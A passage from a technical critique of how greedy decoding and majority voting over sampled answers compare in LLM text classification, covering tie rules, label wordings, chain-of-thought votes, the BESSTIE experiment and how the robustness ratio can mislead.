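| 0.70 | 0.77 | 97% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.83 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Greedy decoding and voting over samples give different labels only on texts where the model is close to undecided. On those texts, sampling noise usually lowers accuracy. Suppose 100 texts all have a raw probability of 0.57 for the preferred label, and that label is correct for 57 of them. Greedy decoding labels those 57 correctly. The vote labels about 42 of them correctly, plus about 12 of the other 43 by chance, for a total of about 53. Voting can beat greedy decoding only on a group of texts where the preferred label is wrong more than half the time, and a coin flip would also beat greedy decoding on such a group.

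More samples reduce the noise, but slowly. At 0.60 per draw, a vote needs about 65 samples to return the preferred label 95% of the time. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a general bound for the case where the correct answer is the model's favourite. If there are $m$ possible answers and the favourite leads the runner-up by a margin $\Delta$ in each draw, the chance that a vote of $b$ samples fails to return it is at most

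$$(m-1)\exp\left(-\frac{b\,\Delta^2}{2}\right)$$

With two labels and a margin of 0.2 (0.60 against 0.40), the bound for ten samples is 82%, far above the actual error rate of 27%. The bound falls to 5% only at 150 samples. The formula is more useful for showing that the error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, and that halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

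### Ties with an even number of samples

Ten is an awkward number of votes for a two-label task because the votes can tie. When the preferred label has a probability of 0.60 per draw, one set of ten votes in five ends in a tie. If the scoring program counts every tie as a success for the preferred label, its rate rises from 73% to about 83%. If it counts them as failures, the rate drops to 63%. The tie rule can therefore change the result by 20 percentage points on close texts, with the same model and the same samples.

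Joshi and colleagues give no tie rule for GLUE, but a formula in their later experiment on sentiment and sarcasm treats ties as successes. If $q$ is now the chance that one sample is correct, they write the chance that a vote of $k$ samples is correct as

$$\sum_{j=\lceil k/2 \rceil}^{k} \binom{k}{j} q^j (1-q)^{k-j}$$

The sum starts at half of $k$, so with ten samples it counts a five-five tie as a win. If a model has no preference between two labels ($q = 0.5$), the formula therefore gives each label a 62% chance of winning, and these add up to more than 100%. An odd $k$ avoids this problem. With three labels, the formula also misses votes that the correct label wins with less than half of the total, such as four to three to three.

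If the GLUE scoring program had the same flaw, it would inflate voting's score most on texts where the samples split evenly. Rewording may well produce more such texts, which would raise the robustness ratio even if voting made the classifier no more robust. The formula alone doesn't show that this happened, because the program may have used a different rule.

A fixed tie-breaking rule such as "take the label that comes first in the alphabet" is repeatable but favours one class. In sentiment classification it would give every tie to "negative". If each draw has a 0.60 chance of giving the correct label, a vote over ten samples would label a negative review correctly 83% of the time and a positive review only 63%. Breaking ties with a coin flip treats both classes alike and gives 73%, but nine samples give the same accuracy. The tenth sample can change a two-label result only by turning a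 five-four lead into a tie, and the coin flips in those cases help and hurt the more probable label equally often.

Li and Long say researchers must fix the tie-breaking rule, along with the prompt and the program that reads the answers, before they look at their test results. A difference of 20 points is a good reason to fix the rule in advance.

### One sample without a vote

Many applications sample one answer and use it. Suppose that each draw gives "positive" with probability 0.8 on a review and 0.7 on its paraphrase. Greedy decoding answers "positive" to both. Two independent samples disagree with probability

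$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

A researcher who measured the flip rate this way would report 38% and might blame the paraphrase. But two samples on the original review alone already disagree 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$), and two samples on the paraphrase 42% of the time. The average of these is 37%. In general, for probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)b = \frac{2a(1-a) + 2b(1-b)}{2} + (a-b)^2$$

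The first term on the right is the disagreement that sampling causes on unchanged texts, and the second is the disagreement that rewording adds. Here the second term is $0.1^2$, or one percentage point. Voting over ten samples for each text reduces the disagreement from 38% to about 11%, which is still higher than the 0% under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding has the higher flip rate if a paraphrase moves the label's probability just across 0.5. When the probability of "positive" falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the greedy label always changes, while independent samples disagree about half the time. Sampling is no more reliable in this case, because each sampled label is close to a coin flip.

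### How large a gap noise can create

Such near-ties can raise the robustness ratio of a vote without making its labels better overall. In an example with 100 texts and two possible labels, the model is confidently right about 75 texts and confidently wrong about 10, both before and after rewording. On the other 15, rewording lowers the raw probability of the correct label from 0.57 to 0.43.

| | Greedy | Vote of ten (expected) |
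|---|---|---|
| Correct on the originals | 90 | 86 |
| Correct on the reworded texts | 75 | 79 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Voting loses four correct labels on the originals and gains four on the reworded texts, so both decoders produce 165 correct labels in total. Yet the decoding gap is nearly 0.09, well within the range that the 2026 comparison reports. If the 15 texts moved from 0.65 to 0.35 instead, the gap would be less than 0.03.

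Noise could produce GPT-4o's largest reported gap, 0.16, only under much more favourable conditions. If greedy decoding has 90% clean accuracy and a ratio of 0.75, the lowest in GPT-4o's range, it loses 22 or 23 correct labels per 100 texts after rewording. The probability of the correct label would have to fall from about 0.55 to about 0.45 in every one of those texts. None of the texts that keep their correct label could have a probability close to 0.5, because such texts would lower the vote's ratio. The vote's clean accuracy would also fall to about 83%. With 100 samples instead of ten, the gap would shrink to about 0.03.

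GPT-4o seems too strong a model to be that undecided about more than a fifth of its texts. If it were, its samples would split almost evenly on those texts, and the unpublished disagreement rates would show this. So noise could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is a poor explanation for large gains across many models. If voting produces more correct labels on reworded texts, the cause must lie outside the single-token case, for example in labels that the model can write in several ways or reach through reasoning.

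### Where the proof fails

The proof compares tokens, but the vote counts labels. These can differ even for one-token answers, because an extraction rule may read both "positive" and "Positive" as the same label. Greedy decoding and voting can also differ when some tokens are unreadable as labels. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40, "positive" 0.35 and "negative" 0.25, and generation stops after one token, greedy decoding returns "The", which is a parse failure. A vote that ignores unreadable answers will tend towards "positive". This advantage comes from discarding unreadable answers, so an operator could get it without sampling by allowing only the label tokens. vLLM has a setting for this, which it applies before both greedy decoding and sampling.

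Some settings change how tokens rank. vLLM's documentation separates the steps that can affect the greedy choice, such as adding a bias to specified tokens, from those that can't. A repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, can also change the ranking, for instance if a worked example in the prompt contains one of the labels. vLLM applies these changes before it chooses a token by either method, so they invalidate the proof only if the greedy and sampled runs use different settings.

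A few samplers are designed to remove the most likely token. One is XTC ("exclude top choices"), described in the documentation of llama-cpp-d, a programming interface to llama.cpp (*SamplerChain.xtc*, 2026). With a probability that the user sets, XTC discards every token above a threshold except the least likely of them. If both labels are above the threshold and XTC acts on most draws, the vote converges to the label that greedy decoding rejects. Joshi and colleagues list only temperature and top-p for GLUE, so nothing suggests that XTC affected their results.

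The draws must also be independent. If a program sends the same random seed with all ten requests, it may get the same answer ten times, and the vote is then no better than one sample.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding differences can reverse a close greedy choice, and voting does not fix this. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A vote of ten samples would return "eggs" about 50.2% of the time, so without stored seeds the result would vary from run to run even if the arithmetic were repeatable.

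## Longer answers: how a vote can overturn the greedy label

When an answer is several tokens long, a vote over many samples can pick a different label from the greedy one, because the vote adds up all the answers that lead to the same label. Joshi and colleagues call it a "hidden majority" when the correct label wins the vote but the greedy answer gives another. The vote and the greedy answer can differ when the model words one label in several ways, when it writes reasoning before the label, or when the greedy answer contains no label that the extraction rule can read.

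### One label in several wordings

Suppose a model classifies a positive film review, and its first token has the probabilities below. For simplicity, "The" always continues as "The sentiment is positive".

| First token | Label of the full answer | Probability | After T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | negative | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Positive | positive | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The | positive | 0.25 | 0.24 |
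| other | none | 0.05 | 0 |

Greedy decoding writes "Negative", because 0.40 is the largest single probability. But the two positive answers together have a probability of 0.55, or 0.54 with the sampling settings in the last column. The probability of a label $a$ is the sum over all answers $y$ from which the extraction rule $\phi$ reads it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=a} p(y \mid x)$$

As the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the label with the highest total probability, here "positive". If a coin flip settles ties, a vote of ten samples returns "positive" about 60% of the time and a vote of 100 does so about 79% of the time, while greedy decoding never returns it.

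Temperature can change which label wins a large vote here, unlike with single-token labels. Below a temperature of about 0.54, "Negative" is more probable than both positive answers combined, so the vote converges to the greedy label. A stricter top-p has the same effect. At $T = 0.7$, a top-p of 0.7 removes "The" and leaves "negative" with 60% of the draws.

The majority also depends on how the sentence ends and how the program reads it. If "The sentiment is" were followed by "positive" only 60% of the time and by "negative" otherwise, the totals would be 0.45 for positive and 0.50 for negative. If the program read only the first word, it would find no label in "The sentiment is positive", and "negative" would win the vote.

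A paraphrase can shift probability from one wording of the answer to another without changing the total for either label. In the next table, the paraphrase makes the model more likely to answer in a full sentence.

| | Original review | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "The sentiment is positive" | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| "Negative" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| other | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Greedy label | positive | negative |
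| Total for positive | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total for positive, T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The greedy label is right on the original and wrong on the paraphrase. A vote of ten samples is right about 60% of the time on both, so it is less accurate than greedy decoding on the original and more accurate on the paraphrase. Across the two texts, the vote gives 1.2 correct labels on average, against 1 for greedy decoding. Many texts of this kind would produce a real gap between the two decoding methods, and the gap would grow with more samples.

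A vote can also overturn a correct greedy label. If the same review were negative, greedy decoding would get the paraphrase right and a large vote would get it wrong. Joshi and colleagues discuss only the case where the vote corrects a greedy error. In their example, each sample is correct with probability 0.6, the greedy answer is wrong because an incorrect wording has a slightly higher probability, and a vote of nine is right 73% of the time. They also write that a large vote's accuracy can approach 1 when a single sample's chance of being correct is between 0.3 and 0.7. With two labels, this is true only when that chance is above 0.5.

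The GLUE prompts specified restricted answers such as A, B or C, which can be worded in few ways. A model could still divide its probability among "A", "(A)" and "Answer: A". A hidden majority would arise only if the model spread the correct letter's probability over several such forms while concentrating the wrong letter's on one, and did so more often after rewording. Checking whether this happened would require the outputs, which are unpublished.

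### Reasoning before the label

Researchers often ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which they call chain-of-thought prompting. The probability of a label is then a sum over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that end in it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r, a \mid x)$$

Greedy decoding follows one chain, and an early mistake in it usually carries through to the label. Wang and colleagues, who call voting over chains self-consistency, give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the US. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B stated that it was and answered "yes". Two sampled answers reached "no", one by naming Albany, New York and the other by comparing the two populations. Wang and colleagues note that the population figures in the second answer are slightly wrong, so a sample can reach the correct label through partly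 wrong reasoning.

When an answer includes reasoning, no simple calculation can replace sampling, because there are too many possible chains of reasoning to list them all, as one can with a few wordings. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes the exact sum over these chains as intractable and estimates it from the share of samples that give the majority answer.

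Wang and colleagues also tested the method on entailment, the kind of task that MNLI represents in GLUE. They used ANLI, for which people wrote examples to mislead models in three rounds; e-SNLI, a dataset with written explanations; and RTE, one of the nine GLUE tasks. These are the accuracies of PaLM-540B in percent:

| Test | Label without reasoning | Greedy reasoning | Vote over reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
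| ANLI, round 1 | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |

Voting is more accurate than greedy reasoning on every test, by 3 to 10 points. It beats a label given without reasoning by 8 to 9 points on ANLI, but by only 2.6 on e-SNLI and 1.5 on RTE. On those last two tests, writing out the reasoning lowered the greedy decoder's accuracy by about five points, and most of the gain from voting made up for that loss. An operator with an easy classification task could get nearly the same accuracy from a direct label, with a small fraction of the computation. PaLM dates from 2022, so newer models may behave differently.

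Searching harder for the single most probable answer does not reveal the answer that most samples would reach. Wang and colleagues compared voting with beam search on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, using the 20-billion-parameter model UL2. Greedy decoding scored 23.6%, beam search with ten parallel answers scored 16.1%, and a vote over ten samples scored 25.3%. The vote's score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so only its lead over beam search is larger than the noise.

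In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tested robustness directly, although the task was arithmetic and they altered the worked examples in the prompt, not the question. They replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones, kept the final answers, and tested Google's LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Correct examples | Corrupted examples | Share of accuracy kept |
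|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.1% | 14.9% | 87% |
| Vote of 40 | 27.7% | 23.4% | 84% |

They conclude that self-consistency improves robustness to imperfect prompts, because voting with corrupted examples is still more accurate than greedy decoding with correct ones. By the measure Joshi and colleagues use, voting is slightly less robust, because it keeps a smaller share of its own accuracy when the examples are corrupted. Voting raised accuracy with both correct and corrupted examples but did not reduce the accuracy lost to corruption.

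### Answers without a readable label

When the greedy answer contains no label, a vote that ignores unreadable answers can still return the correct label, as in the earlier example of the one-word answer "The". If the program counts "unreadable" as its own category, that category can win the vote.

Unreadable answers change the robustness ratio only if rewording makes them more or less common. If greedy decoding loses 5% of its correct labels to unreadable answers on both the original and the reworded texts, the losses cancel. Unreadable answers could produce GPT-4o's largest gap, a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.91, only if greedy decoding gave no readable label for about 18% of the reworded texts and always gave one for the originals. That seems very unlikely for a strong model that only has to choose a letter.

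Length limits can create unreadable answers too. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compares one deterministic answer with a vote, usually of 20 samples, on multiple-choice medical questions. In the vote, ordinary models had a limit of ten tokens, and reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, had a limit of 4,096. Ten tokens are enough for "The sentiment is positive" but not for an explanation that ends with the label. The study counts a vote only if a verifier has confirmed the chosen option.

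Greedy decoding is a doubtful baseline for reasoning models. OpenAI fixed the temperature at 1 when it released o1-preview in 2024, which ruled out greedy decoding. In 2025, DeepSeek recommended a temperature of about 0.6 for R1 to prevent endless repetition, and Alibaba's Qwen team warned against greedy decoding in Qwen3's reasoning mode for similar reasons. Recommendations for newer models may differ. A model that repeats itself until it reaches the length limit never gives a label, so part of a vote's advantage on such a model may come from avoiding loops. Adding a single sample at the developer's recommended settings as a second baseline would show how much.

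### Voting in recent classification studies

Since 2025, results for classification have been mixed. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), self-consistency was the only prompting method that scored below the baseline for GPT-4o mini on SST-2. The model repeatedly gave the same wrong label, mostly labeling positive reviews as negative. The temperature was only 0.2, so the samples probably differed little and voting could correct few errors. The prompt used with the vote may well have caused the lower score.

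*Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) also shows no consistent gain from voting. It gave smaller models reasoning written by a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, then took a majority vote over repeated answers at temperature 0, where answers vary only slightly between runs. On the validation data, the vote left the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unchanged and lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter one from 0.78 to 0.75. On the test data, both Llama models improved slightly. Voting lowered Ministral 8B's score on both sets at temperature 0 but raised it on the test set at 0.5. The paper nevertheless calls self-consistency effective against unstable predictions. The effects are small and some change sign between the two datasets, so chance is enough to explain them.

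The best recent evidence for sampling comes from models that grade text. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared their ratings with those of human judges. A majority vote over three sampled ratings was more accurate on average than a single sampled rating, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy. Hidden majorities would produce this pattern, but both models reason before they answer, and their developers advise against greedy decoding.

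Unlike these studies, *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and Wojtczak, 2026) counts how often a vote corrects a wrong greedy answer and how often it replaces a correct one with a wrong one. It tests small models on reasoning tasks. Votes over five sampled answers turned correct greedy answers into wrong ones on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. For one Qwen model on competition mathematics, this happened more often than the reverse, and voting scored three points lower than greedy decoding.

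Yang and colleagues also calculated the performance of an ideal rule that knows in advance which prompts need a vote. In all 12 combinations they tested, this rule was more accurate than voting every time and used 23–30% as much computation. No real system has that knowledge, so their practical version uses signals from the greedy answer to decide when to vote. It reduces computation by 36–79% and keeps about 98% of the vote's accuracy, but the lower ends of the confidence intervals are only 76–86%.

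A vote may have fewer errors to correct when the model is stronger. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains on reasoning tasks level off early and sometimes turn into losses at high sample counts. The paper attributes the losses to noise on problems the model had already solved. But more votes at the same settings reduce noise, so a better explanation is that the model's most common answer to some problems is wrong, and more samples make that answer more likely to win.

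### The BESSTIE experiment

The largest claims about hidden majorities in classification come from a second experiment by Joshi and colleagues, on sentiment and sarcasm. It compares the accuracy of greedy decoding and voting on unaltered texts, so it does not measure robustness to rewording.

The texts come from *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of Google reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English. (This is Aditya Joshi, not Tanmay Joshi, the first author of *Stochastic CHAOS*.) The dataset includes only reviews with two or four stars, because those with one or five were too easy to classify. A small classifier scored 0.96 on the extreme reviews and 0.79 on the moderate ones. This difficulty makes moderate reviews a good place to look for divided answers.

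The 2026 experiment tests 12 open models. Each prompt contains four or eight labelled examples, drawn at random from the training data, followed by the text to classify. Joshi and colleagues compare the greedy label with votes of 4, 16 and 64 samples. They call the vote "best-of-k", a term that usually means picking one answer with a separate scoring method.

They report that greedy accuracy often lies between 40% and 65%, that a vote over 16 samples frequently reaches 60–80%, and that using 64 samples adds another 2 to 5 points. For most models, the 16-sample vote beats greedy decoding by 8 to 22 points. These accuracy curves should appear in the figure marked "Placeholder".

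For ten of the models, the authors also plot the gain as a surface over temperature and number of samples. The captions give the highest gain on each surface, in percentage points:

| Model | Sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | 15 | 18 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 14 | 17 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 17 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 9 | 17 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 6 | 13 |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 6 |
| Phi-2 | 11 | 5 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 8 | 8 |
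| LLaMA-3 70B | 5 | 10 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 7 | 7 |

These peaks average about 10 points for sentiment and 11 for sarcasm. They contradict the text in several places:

- The text suggests that LLaMA-3 8B may rise from about 55% to 75% on sentiment, and that Mixtral-8×7B makes a comparable jump. Their peaks are 6 and 7 points.
- The text mentions several gains of 22 points or more with 16 samples, but no surface rises above 18. Only LLaMA-2 7B and the doubtful "LLaMA-3 7B" have no surface, so they would have to supply all of those gains.
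- Phi-2 appears in the text among the models that gain more on sarcasm. Its caption gives 11 points for sentiment and 5 for sarcasm.

The surfaces also contradict the text on large votes. Mistral-7B's gain on sentiment collapses towards zero above 32 samples, and Phi-2's gain on sarcasm does the same at larger counts, whereas the text reports that accuracy is still rising at 64. Joshi and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy answers overwhelming the signal in very large votes. But at a fixed temperature, adding samples does not make individual answers noisier, so the vote's accuracy should level off unless the model slightly favours a wrong label on many texts.

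They also describe narrow ranges of temperature outside which the gains disappear. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found, by contrast, that temperature changes the individual answers but rarely the final answer of a vote. The worked example with "The sentiment is positive" shows that temperature can matter in principle. But it would produce a sharp ridge across a whole dataset only if many texts switched labels at about the same temperature.

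The colour scale runs from 0 to 25 points, so a setting where voting is worse than greedy decoding looks the same as one with no gain. Losses probably occur at some settings, since the surfaces include single random samples at temperatures up to 1.

### Labels and baselines in BESSTIE

Joshi and colleagues describe the sentiment task as a choice between positive, negative and neutral, but the dataset has no neutral label. Srirag and colleagues asked their annotators to choose between positive, negative and "discard", removed the discarded texts, and treated both tasks as having two labels. If the 2026 prompts offered "neutral", every neutral answer was wrong. A vote could then beat greedy decoding whenever the greedy answer was "neutral" but most sampled answers were correct. That gain would disappear if the prompts offered only the dataset's two labels.

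The sarcasm accuracies look low beside that of a program that always answers "not sarcastic". Srirag and colleagues used only the Reddit comments for this task, and 27% of those in the test set are sarcastic, so the program would be right on about 73% of them. On all the test texts, including the reviews, it would be right on 86%. If greedy accuracy on sarcasm is between 40% and 65%, the models do much worse than this program, and a vote that raises accuracy to 70% would still be less accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when the classes are this uneven, which is why Srirag and colleagues report an F-score averaged over the two classes.

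The correct labels are uncertain too. One annotator labelled the texts for each variety of English, and a second annotator checked 50 of them. Their agreement on sarcasm, corrected for chance, was between 0.47 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For some comments, then, whether the majority was "hidden" or just wrong depends on which annotator's label is treated as correct.

### Entropy and the hidden majority

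To explain the gains, Joshi and colleagues measure how evenly 16 samples divide among the labels. If $\hat{p}(a)$ is the share of samples with label $a$ and $C$ is the number of labels, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_a \hat{p}(a)\log \hat{p}(a)$$

$H$ is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when the labels are equally common. For each model and task, the authors average $H$ over all texts and plot it against the gain from voting. They report gains below 5 points where the average is under 0.2, gains of 10 to 20 points between 0.3 and 0.7, and very small gains above 0.8. They think hidden majorities occur in the middle range.

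An average cannot show this, because a model with an average entropy of 0.5 might give moderately divided answers to every text, or unanimous answers to half of them and evenly split answers to the rest. For a single text with two labels, an entropy between 0.3 and 0.7 means the winning label has 13 to 15 of the 16 votes. If that label were correct and the greedy answer wrong, one random sample would usually be enough to get the correct label. The paper's own example, in which the correct label has a probability of 0.6, has an entropy of 0.97, which is in the range where the paper reports almost no gain.

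The mistaken third label may also distort the scale. If they set $C = 3$ for sentiment, an even split between "positive" and "negative" has an entropy of 0.63 instead of 1. It would then fall in the middle range, even though it is the greatest possible uncertainty between the only two real labels.

A direct test would count the texts where greedy decoding is wrong and the vote is right, and the texts where the reverse is true. Joshi and colleagues write that they "frequently" observe the first kind, but they give neither count. Large counts would be surprising given their prompts, because every worked example ends in a bare label, which encourages the model to answer in the same form. If the model always words a label the same way, that label's probability can't be split among several wordings, which is how greedy decoding could miss the majority label.

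### Recovering the majority without sampling

Allowing only tokens that begin a valid label prevents unreadable answers, but it does not recover a majority that is split between different wordings. In the first worked example, the restriction discards the 0.25 probability that the model had assigned to a positive answer in a full sentence. This leaves "Negative" at 0.40 and "Positive" at 0.30, or 57% and 43% after rescaling. Greedy decoding still gives "negative", and a large vote now gives the same label.

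Adding up the probabilities of different wordings solves that problem. The program writes down the likely wordings of each label and asks the model for the probability of each complete answer, which is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

It then adds these up for each label. In the example, "positive" gets 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55 and "negative" gets 0.40. An infinite vote at temperature 1 would give the same result, but sampling noise makes a vote of ten fail 40% of the time. The model only scores a few short strings and generates no text.

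The list should contain the same wordings for every label, because a list with five ways to say "positive" and one way to say "negative" would favour "positive". The list need not be complete. The wordings in the example cover 95% of the probability, and "positive" leads by 0.15, so the missing 5% could not change the winner. The method requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not offer.

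Weighting sampled votes by their probability is worse than a plain vote. Sampling already returns probable answers more often, so weighting counts probability twice. In the example at temperature 1, "negative" would get $0.40^2 = 0.16$ and "positive" $0.30^2 + 0.25^2 \approx 0.153$, which repeats the greedy error. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with PaLM-540B on GSM8K, where a plain vote scored 74.4%, a vote weighted by raw probability 59.9%, and greedy decoding 56.5%.

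Summing probabilities could also help explain the GLUE result. If the vote does better on reworded texts because models spread the correct label over several wordings, adding up the probabilities of those wordings should reproduce most of its advantage without sampling. If the advantage disappears, different wordings are not its cause.

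## What the robustness ratio measures and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A decoder can have a higher robustness ratio and still give fewer correct labels on every test set. In this invented example, greedy decoding is more accurate than voting both before and after rewording:

| | Greedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the originals | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the reworded texts | 0.72 | 0.70 |
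| Accuracy lost | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Robustness ratio | 0.80 | 0.875 |

The vote has the higher ratio only because its accuracy on the original texts is lower. An operator who chose it for its ratio would get ten fewer correct labels per 100 original texts and two fewer per 100 reworded ones, while generating ten times as many answers. Even a coin flip has a ratio of 1, because rewording the texts does not change its expected accuracy. Correcting for chance does not reverse the ranking. If the task has two labels and 0.5 is subtracted from each accuracy, the vote's ratio is still higher, at 0.67 against 0.55.

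### Why divide by clean accuracy

Joshi and colleagues divide by clean accuracy to separate what they call competence from generalization, and research on image classifiers supports the idea. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a hypothetical model that falls from 80% to 75% on a changed test set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although the second is slightly more accurate on the changed set. Models that are more accurate on the original images are usually more accurate on changed ones too, so accuracy on changed images alone would mostly measure general skill.

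This reasoning suits a comparison between models, but the GLUE experiment compares two decoders for the same model, and an operator can switch between them. For that choice, accuracy on the texts the operator expects to receive matters more than the fraction of accuracy the model keeps on reworded texts.

Taori and colleagues saw the same danger and proposed two measures. Let $C$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $P$ its accuracy on the changed one. They fit a line $\beta$ through the results of 78 ordinary models, which predicts $P$ from $C$. Effective robustness is the part of $P$ that the line does not predict:

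$$\rho = P - \beta(C)$$

Relative robustness is the change in $P$ when someone modifies a model, $\tau = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$. A useful modification should raise both effective and relative robustness, but some methods raise only effective robustness. On one test of small changes between video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common network type this training lowered accuracy on the changed frames by 8.5 points on average.

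In the invented example, relative robustness is 0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02, so voting fails this test. The 17 greedy results per task could give a rough line for effective robustness on GLUE, but the result would depend on which clean test set is used. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) found that effective robustness can vary drastically with that choice. If a model has memorised the GLUE originals, a new set of unaltered sentences would give a different line.

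How much of the reported advantage could be an illusion of this kind depends on the size of the gap. Take GPT-4o's largest gap, with ratios of about 0.75 and 0.91, and suppose greedy decoding has a clean accuracy of 0.90. Voting gives more correct labels on the altered texts as long as its own clean accuracy is above

$$0.90 \times \frac{0.75}{0.91} \approx 0.74$$

Voting is very unlikely to lower accuracy on unaltered sentences by 16 points, so a gap this large, if correctly measured, almost certainly means more correct labels. A gap of 0.05 is weaker evidence, because with ratios of 0.80 and 0.85, a drop of little more than five points on the unaltered sentences would cancel the benefit.

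The unpublished accuracies on clean and altered texts under each decoder would settle the question. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), by contrast, reports the score on perturbed texts, its difference from the clean score, and the share of correct predictions that become wrong. That share equals one minus the robustness ratio unless rewording also corrects some errors, in which case it is higher.

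*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) measures robustness mainly by whether a model's outputs stay the same when the input is reworded, to avoid deriving performance and robustness from the same scores. It reports similar trends with every measure tried. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts (unrelated to *Stochastic CHAOS*), instead combines the robustness ratio and the accuracy on perturbed charts into one score. Separate scores are more useful for choosing a decoder, because a gain elsewhere can hide a loss on clean texts in a combined score.

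### Gradual and sudden losses

Greedy decoding and a single random sample lose accuracy in different ways. Suppose a text has two possible labels, each one token long, and sampling uses temperature 1 without top-p. The expected accuracy of one sample is then the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Greedy accuracy on the text stays at 1 as long as the correct label is more probable than the other, and drops to 0 when it becomes less probable.

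| Probability of the correct label | Greedy | One sample | Vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

If rewording lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, greedy decoding stays right and the expected accuracy of a single sample drops by 0.3. If it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.4, greedy decoding goes from right to wrong, while a single sample loses only 0.2. A majority vote over ten samples, with ties settled by a coin flip, loses 0.27 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. The decoder that looks more robust therefore depends on how confident the model was before the rewording.

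Over a whole dataset, sampling's gradual loss of accuracy can give it a better ratio without making it more accurate. Two simple distributions from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, illustrate this. In the first, the probability of the correct label ranges evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the texts, so one sample is right 2/3 of the time and greedy decoding 3/4 of the time. In the second, it ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and both are right half the time. If rewording turned the first distribution into the second, sampling would have a ratio of 0.75 and greedy decoding 0.67, even though sampling would be less accurate on the original texts and equally accurate on the reworded ones.

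The loss from a single sample has an upper limit, which depends on how far the label probabilities move. Let $P$ now be the label distribution for the original text and $Q$ the one for the reworded text. The total variation distance between them is

$$d(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

This is the amount of probability that has to move between labels to turn $P$ into $Q$. Suppose the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.2. The correct label $y$ cannot lose or gain more probability than moves in total, so

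$$|P(y) - Q(y)| \le d(P, Q)$$

If entailment is correct, expected accuracy falls by 0.1, half the limit. With only two labels, the change always equals the distance. For $N$ texts, the change in expected accuracy is at most the average distance:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(P_i(y_i) - Q_i(y_i)\big)\right| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(P_i, Q_i)$$

Greedy decoding has no such limit. If the correct label's probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48, the distance is only 0.04, but greedy accuracy on the text drops from 1 to 0. The greedy label is guaranteed not to change only if the distance is less than half its lead over the next label, assuming greedy decoding returns the most probable label. An operator with access to the probabilities can compute the distance on unlabelled texts.

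### What the GLUE comparison changes at once

The GLUE comparison changes three factors at once: whether the decoder chooses at random, how many answers it produces, and whether a program combines them. Joshi and colleagues credit the difference to stochastic decoding, but their experiment can't show which factor caused it.

Randomness alone may well reduce accuracy. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that greedy decoding generally beat sampling on most tasks they tested. They also found that small models could match or surpass GPT-4-Turbo with a best-of-N approach, but that result involves generating several answers and selecting among them as well as randomness.

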